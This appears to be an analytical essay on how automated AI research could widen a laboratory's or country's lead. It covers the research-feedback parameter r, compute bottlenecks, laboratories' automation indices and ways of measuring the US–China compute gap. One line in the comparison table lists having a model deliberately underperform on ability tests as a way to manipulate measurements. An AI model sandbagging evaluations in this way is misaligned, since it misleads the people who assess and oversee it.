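
Suppose two laboratories have the same chips and the same $r$, but one starts six months ahead and neither can copy the other. Whatever $r$ is, the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly six months later. The lag therefore stays constant, but the amount of progress the leader makes in six months changes. The table assumes that the follower's software is improving threefold a year at the start.

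| Time since the start | Leader's software advantage, $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.7x | 1.7x | 1.8x |
| 2 years | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 4 years | 1.3x | 1.7x | 12x |

A tenfold lead in effective compute is worth about nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap in the last column grows from about two points to ten. Half a year later, the ratio has passed 80. At $r = 0.8$, the lead shrinks to almost nothing, although the follower is still six months behind.

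If the leader also has more chips, it keeps an advantage even when $r$ is below 1. With $R$ times the follower's compute for running AI researchers, its software advantage eventually settles at

$$R^{\,r/(1-r)}$$

At $r = 0.5$, a laboratory with twice as many chips as its rival ends up with software twice as efficient, so its lead in effective compute is 4 to 1. A feedback loop that fades can still magnify a compute lead if laboratories don't copy each other's work.

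### Is r above 1?

The best-known case for acceleration is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought. It argues that once AI has automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A second Forethought paper, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what would follow, assuming that compute stays constant and research labour grows in step with software efficiency. The result depends heavily on $r$ and on how much the first fully automated researchers speed up progress.

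One can estimate $r$ by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, puts the growth in the efficiency of running models at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so

$$r = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including one by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and two by Ho and Whitfill.

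| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

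Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1, where the feedback loop fades. In the earlier example, the outcomes for the two laboratories were very different at 0.8 than at 1.2, and the data can't distinguish between those values.

Tadepalli's result, published in late October 2026, is more cautious than Forethought's because it adds a second condition. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and also take over new tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. If AI only takes over new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more of them. Tadepalli uses the growth of time horizons to estimate the return from taking over new tasks at 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

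Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate of efficiency growth mattered most. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

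### A million researchers and the same chips

None of these estimates account for the fixed number of chips that AI researchers have for testing their ideas. If a laboratory suddenly had a million extra researchers, most of them might spend their time waiting to use the cluster.

How serious this is depends on whether thought can replace experiments. A better researcher might design one careful test where a worse one would run ten. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and they estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how the laboratories changed their mix of the two.

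They got contradictory answers from two measures of research compute. When they measured it in operations, the elasticity was 2.58. At that elasticity, the equal-weights formula used earlier for the economy implies that a laboratory with ten times the researchers and the same chips would do 4.6 times as much research. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each laboratory could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

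If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion requires discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that a constant team of humans could have set one off on its own. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which supports the case for the loop if small experiments are enough. But if researchers need tests at close to full size, a laboratory with enough chips for five full-size training runs can still do only five after its algorithms improve. AI might become better than people at predicting the results of large tests from small ones, which would reduce the need for large tests, but nobody has shown how far that can go.

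The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The assumption could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed over the decade, though it would do no harm if the ratio was constant, even at a different value.

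If reasoning can replace experiments, a laboratory with slightly better AI can widen its lead over a rival with the same chips. If it can't, the laboratory with more chips for experiments keeps its advantage in research, and a small lead in software adds little to that advantage.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to model the whole research process. They ask how much one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a laboratory's research effort. Call that proportional increase $u$. By their estimate, raising algorithmic efficiency by 1% adds 0.065 points, so progress accelerates by itself if

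$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

They set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. With $r$ at 1, an extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any speed-up, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is growth of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' labour is only one of the inputs to research.

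If each point of lead raises research effort by 9%, a laboratory with a 7.5-point lead gets 1.9 times the follower's research effort from the same people and chips, because its AI is better. In time, that extra effort would be worth about four points, which isn't enough to sustain the original lead. If each point raises research effort by 20%, the extra effort would be worth about nine points, and the lead would grow.

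The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With research inputs still growing threefold, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the current figure. But the Llama models discussed earlier gained only about 60% as much capability from extra compute as this calculation assumes, which would raise the original threshold to about 25%.

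An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the rate over that stretch was 19% a point, already above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the true figure is increasing. In a comment published by METR, where two of them work, they say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Such an acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI may become very good at problems a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at messier work. Some of those improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed on that chip. The leader might then pull away for a few months and stall when it reached a part of the research that AI doesn't help with.

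### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. One such benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later, but reproducing a result is only a first step towards finding a new one.

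Anthropic's own measure is its R&D Automation Index, which Favaro and Wright (2026) describe in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They sorted the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company published only the totals, as Tadepalli points out, so outsiders cannot check which tasks Claude leads.

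That is a very fast rise, but 26% of the work is much less than 26% of the way to an explosion. Suppose Claude needed no supervision on those tasks, had unlimited compute for them, and freed the staff to do the rest. By Tadepalli's formula, total research output would still rise at most 2.2-fold, because people would still have to do the other 74%. (This ignores any help Claude gives on tasks it doesn't lead.)

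Anthropic hasn't claimed that its overall pace of progress has doubled. After a survey in which engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, it estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this estimate. Redwood takes it to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times would be enough.

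The two positions imply different limits on the gains from extra labour. In the two-input formula with an elasticity of 0.5, forty times the labour gives 1.95 times the output, close to Anthropic's estimate. Redwood's guess fits an elasticity near 1. This is much the same disagreement that Whitfill and Wu's data did not resolve.

Surveys are weak evidence for either view. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests.

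OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research division was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

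These figures measure activity, which OpenAI itself says is easy to count but hard to relate to progress. It says the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as the figures do. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, so human researchers still decide what to work on. Similarly, the GitHub programmers wrote far more code but didn't release much more software.

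Independent tests have had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These two case studies are better evidence of where the agents failed than of how often.

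METR tested six models on a narrower problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that human contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, though that estimate is very uncertain. The models started from an already highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 each, but they contributed only small improvements. Human contributors had probably already found the best ideas, which is the difficulty that $r$ measures.

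Almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release, so more data would help a great deal. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out.

### The same lag at four times the speed

In a "soft takeoff", AI speeds up progress gradually and for everybody. Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead of a given number of months then contains more and more progress, so an ordinary lead could become decisive without getting longer and without a sudden leap by one laboratory.

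The arithmetic is simple:

$$\text{capability gap} = \text{pace of progress} \times \text{lag}$$

At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, a six-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points. If progress quadruples to 60 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the gap is 30 points. By the conversions used earlier, a 7.5-point gap corresponds to a sevenfold compute lead, and the leader can do tasks about three times as long as the follower can. A 30-point gap corresponds to a compute lead of about 2,000-fold and to tasks more than 60 times as long.

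The gap widens this much only if the lag stays at six months. It did in the example of the two laboratories, but only because neither could copy the other. Real followers stay close partly by imitating the leader, and AI can speed up imitation too. An agent that helps the leader invent a method can also help the follower work out how it was done. If imitation also becomes four times as fast, the lag falls to six weeks and the gap stays at 7.5 points.

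The outcome may fall between these cases, because some parts of catching up are easier to speed up than others. Suppose a follower with a six-month lag spends three months working out the leader's method and three months training a model with it (Epoch AI's rough figure for training).

| What becomes four times as fast for the follower | Lag | Gap at 60 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 30 points |
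| Working out the method | 3.75 months | 19 points |
| Working out the method and training | 1.5 months | 7.5 points |

In the middle row, the follower has too few chips to shorten the training run, and the gap more than doubles. A lead in compute can therefore make Kokotajlo's premise partly true even when ideas spread quickly.

Recent history provides a rough test. Progress at the capability frontier seems to have become almost twice as fast in April 2024. If followers had stayed the same number of months behind, their gap in capability points should have widened since then. But the lag in months seems to have shortened in some comparisons, such as AISI's cyber tests of open-weight models. This suggests that imitation sped up along with the frontier. However, CAISI thought China's lag was growing in 2026, and much of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which turned out to be unusually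 easy to copy.

Automated research might be harder to copy, because the leader can use its best model internally for months before selling access to it. Until then, a follower can't distil that model and has to do its own research with a weaker one. Epoch AI expects that running more of the best AIs on research could widen the capability gap in the next few years even if the compute gap doesn't change. In the extreme case, the leader gains 60 points a year while the follower still gains 15, and the gap grows from 7.5 points to 52.5 in a year.

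## Should a lead be measured in compute at all?

The American lead over China in computing power is three to one, seven to one or fourteen to one, depending on what one counts. All three ratios come from reasonable published estimates, but they imply very different answers to how long the lead would last. Some critics would drop all of them, because a government can't learn what its rival's AI can do from a count of chips.

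### The same lead in different units

Counting chips gives the lowest ratio. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. About 2.7 million of China's were versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and most of the rest were Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS acknowledges that American chips perform better, so the gap in compute is larger than the gap in chips.

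The size of a lead can depend on whether it is measured in chips or in operations per second. One of Huawei's machines connects 384 Ascend chips, about five times as many as Nvidia puts in the comparable system, but each has only a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, according to SemiAnalysis. Huawei's machine therefore performs less than twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's.

Analysts therefore usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on known computing clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the world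 total and China 15%, or five to one.

The largest ratio comes from comparing single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. SpaceXAI's site in Memphis had 1.11 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, forecast for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
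| Share of AI compute sold since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Electrical power, Colossus 2 and Horinger | 946 MW | 170 MW | 6 to 1 |
| Estimated cost of the same two sites | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Compute at the same two sites | 1.11 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 14 to 1 |

Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt and per dollar as the other site. Comparing the two by electricity supply would therefore understate the American advantage by more than half.

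Which site is largest also depends on the unit. By power, Colossus 2 comes second to the 1,037 MW New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of those two sites could easily be wrong. The gap between either of them and Horinger is much too large for such an error to explain, although China may have bigger sites that Epoch hasn't found.

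### Capacity for running agents

Operations per second are also a poor guide to how much work a chip can do when running a trained model. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents are working on long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian-language report on the index, describes the standard workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens already stored in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip's result depends on the size and speed of its memory and its links to other chips, as well as its arithmetic speed.

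Measured by capacity for running agents, one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight of the older H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak operations per second. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch's published figures don't divide this capacity between countries, but a rough calculation is possible. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supply half of the world's peak operations and 73% of its capacity for running agents. Suppose China had no Blackwell chips and everyone else had them in equal proportion. A lead of seven to one in operations would then become a lead of about 14 to one in capacity for running agents.

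The true ratio may be lower. Smugglers may have brought Blackwell chips into China, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has fast memory for its modest computing speed. The index also leaves out software quality. When Epoch checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output.

### How well can anyone count China's chips?

Outsiders know much less about China's stock of compute than about America's. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

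ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two attempts at better estimates of China's compute. One analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and access to Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's chatbots, businesses, surveillance systems and laboratories need, and got 2.8 million. The two didn't share their results until both had finished.

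The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The second analyst found a need for about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then scaled that up by assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The analyst considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. One clue is that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, since those chips stay outside China and renting them is generally legal.

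Chinese chips may also be less useful than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. ChinaTalk's total and Epoch's 10% share both assume that Chinese chips deliver their rated performance.

### The case for compute

Despite these problems, compute has an advantage over tests of models because analysts can estimate it before a model is trained. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI dated each stage from satellite photographs, using details such as spinning cooling fans and parked cars. It projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, based on a building now under construction.

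Heim and Koessler give regulators further reasons to measure compute. Training compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without revealing the developer's methods. A rule based on compute is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. After training, compute also limits how many copies of a model a company or country can run.

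Those arguments work best for a company that has to answer to its own government, and less well for a rival state, which has no such obligation. CSIS expects China to hide what it can, for example by disguising large clusters as aluminium smelters or placing them in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use attracts little attention. CSIS also suggests that China's published target of 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations per second) for a national computing network may be a deliberate distraction.

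CSIS's use of that target shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. CSIS estimates that leading American laboratories would have 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024, about 30 times the Chinese target. The estimate counts each H100 as four petaflops, the chip's top advertised speed for 8-bit arithmetic, but an H100 performs at about one petaflop in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit operations, the ratio is about seven to one.

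### National totals and concentrated compute

CSIS would still measure competition between the United States and China mainly in compute. But it argues that the contest depends on whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, which national totals don't show. It compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need as many warheads as its rival. By its estimate, China could already match training runs on 100,000 chips and might later manage runs on 300,000 to 500,000. It expects this strategy to fail by about 2030, when a single model may need millions of chips.

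The estimates for 2026 partly support CSIS. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, it has more than twice as much compute as Colossus 2, enough for a very large training run if the government could pool all of it. There is little public sign of such pooling. Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, only matches the site that was the world's largest two years earlier, in August 2024, which was a Google data centre according to Epoch AI's records. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes China's allocation of chips among its companies as inefficient.

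American compute is also dispersed. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the top AI laboratories don't use much of the global total. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. Comparing single sites can also miss training runs spread across several sites. CSIS says China reportedly already trains models this way.

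So the right total depends on the purpose. The compute one laboratory can bring together matters most for who trains the best model, while a country's total stock matters more for how many businesses, researchers and soldiers can use AI at once.

### What compute leaves out

Researchers prefer effective compute to physical compute because physical compute ignores algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better guide to what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. They still advise regulators to count physical operations, because effective compute is much harder to measure. A regulator can check a cloud provider's bill but can't determine a training method's efficiency from the hardware, and estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ enormously.

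They also recommend using compute only as a first filter. A model that exceeds the compute threshold gets closer scrutiny, and tests of what it can do then determine which safeguards it needs. A strategist could treat a rival's data centres the same way, as a reason to investigate further rather than a measurement of the threat.

One part of their advice is out of date. In 2024 they recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later refinement usually used about 1% as much compute. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that the initial training run's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute has fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7%, as laboratories have shifted to later stages of training. Counting only the initial run would now miss most of the compute that makes a model capable.

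Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, raise a more basic objection in *The LLM Mirage* (2026). They argue that the danger of an AI system does not depend mainly on how much compute went into it. Ukraine's army uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, and runs them on small Nvidia computers far less powerful than a data-centre chip such as the H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun contains images for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, which also doesn't require a giant cluster.

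This is a strong objection to the idea that a country with few chips is harmless, but a weaker one to using compute to compare two great powers. If a small, cheap model can guide a drone, both powers can have one, so both are past the threshold described earlier and neither gains an advantage from owning more data centres. Compute still matters for tasks that only the largest models can do, but other tasks matter in war too.

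Gupta and Reddie also blame the focus on compute for America's unstable export policy. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for chip exports in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind the framework. That December, the administration allowed sales of H200s to approved Chinese customers. Gupta and Reddie argue that the dispute turned into a negotiation over business interests because nobody had defined the harm that the rules were supposed to prevent. They would rather test systems continually for abilities useful as weapons. Such tests would measure the right thing, but the Chinese army is unlikely to submit its models for testing, and an administration that wanted to sell chips could probably get around a test as well.

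### Comparing the alternatives

No single measure does well on every count.

| Measure | When it becomes visible | How well it compares rivals | How easily someone can manipulate it | What it predicts best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | A year or more before the model exists | Well, if both sides use the same unit and hide little | Hard for a company under audit, easier for a state | Who can train the next large model |
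| Months of lag | Once the follower catches up | Simply, but it depends on release dates | Leaders can withhold models; followers can tune theirs to the tests | How long a head start lasts |
| Capability index | Soon after a model's release | Well for general ability, poorly for specialities | Moderately, by tuning to popular tests | Broad usefulness in research and office work |
| Tests of a named ability | Before release, if testers have access | Very well, for that ability only | By withholding a model or having it underperform | Advantage in that field, such as cyber operations |
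| Inference capacity | When chips are sold | Well in principle, but without a national breakdown so far | About as hard as for compute | How much AI work a country can do |
| Adoption | Often years later | Poorly, because the indicators disagree | Easily, by exaggerating in surveys and announcements | Economic growth |

Capability indices and months of lag measure results, so a follower that makes up for scarce chips with clever methods gets credit for it. But an average across abilities can hide who leads in the one that matters. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's general index but trailed it by three in software engineering.

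The choice of tests also affects comparisons between countries. In late 2026, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Ahmed notes that the gap had recently widened partly because the index added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

A government worried about a particular threat learns most from tests of the specific abilities involved. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of cyber abilities. Mantell and Stewart report that the average lag on the general index since January had been four months. A defence ministry that used the general figure would expect open-weight models to be able to attack its networks earlier than they actually could.

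Even a test of the right ability doesn't measure what people do with the model. In June and September 2026, Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5.

Adoption is the measure closest to economic advantage, and China might be ahead on it. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most advanced models and China as betting on rapid use across its economy. According to RAND's report, Beijing aims to have a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan as accepting a lag in compute and models for about ten years while competing on applications.

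Despite these goals, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk estimates that paid business use of AI models in China is about 40% of the American level, though it acknowledges that companies disclose very little. Revenue understates the benefit of a free model that a factory runs on its own computers, and a survey may count a firm that has only tried a chatbot. No measure of adoption yet shows conclusively which country is ahead.

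### How far ahead is far enough?

The choice of measure affects the decision of how much to slow AI development, which American companies and officials were debating in late 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because slowing by more would let Chinese projects overtake them.

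Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, that stricter export controls would give the United States enough of a lead to feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked people there "How far ahead is far ahead?", none had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

Amodei's rule can at least be turned into arithmetic. Suppose the leader is $T$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $f$ of its usual pace, while the follower continues at the pace both had before. The lead then lasts

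$$\frac{T}{1-f} \text{ months.}$$

With a lead of six months, American laboratories could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for 12. The difficulty is choosing $T$. In the table, the rows for chips and compute show how long China would take to reach the present American total if its stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025.

| Measure of the lead | Months until China reaches the present American level |
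|---|---|
| General ability of the best open-weight models | 4 |
| Cyber ability of the best open-weight models | 6 to 7 |
| Number of AI chips (3 to 1) | 12 |
| National compute (7 to 1) | 22 |
| Computing power of the largest known site | about 24 |

The first two rows are approximate for China, since they compare open-weight models with closed ones. The times in the last three may be too short, because export controls make it hard for China to triple its stock each year. Even so, the possible pause ranges from four months to about two years.

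These measures apply to different kinds of slowdown. If laboratories stop training more capable models but keep installing chips, their lead in models shrinks while their lead in compute survives. They could use the chips to serve customers during the pause and to train larger models afterwards, which might restore much of their lead in models. If they also stop building data centres, they lose this way of recovering. So the length of a pause in training should be judged against how far rivals lag in models, not in compute.

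A reserve doesn't protect against dangerous abilities that a follower gains during the pause. If the follower learns to break into power grids, it keeps that ability when the leader starts training again. A government should therefore measure how many months the follower lags on such an ability and compare that with the time defenders need. A nine-month lead, for example, is too short if repairing the important systems takes a year.

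The rule also assumes that the follower keeps its old pace. Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from new American models, so they would probably slow down too if fewer appeared. In that case a pause could last longer than $T$.

Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models have trailed consistently, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe that China is about to win. One is electricity, of which China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity, and Qian argues that China lacks advanced chips and memory, not power. She objects similarly to arguments from talent and data. DeepSeek, for example, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

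Her criticism is persuasive against people who switch measures whenever one looks reassuring. If any Chinese advantage counts as proof that the lead is too small, no lead will be large enough, not even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks attainable.

Some of the anxiety is still reasonable, because every measured lag covers only models that outsiders can see. CSIS warns that the United States may discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. If CSIS is right, a measured lead of six months could already have disappeared. Counting compute is most useful as a check on that fear. A secret project aiming to overtake the American laboratories would probably need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, along with the buildings, power and cooling to run them. Spreading those chips over many sites would make them harder to find but also harder to use for a single training run.
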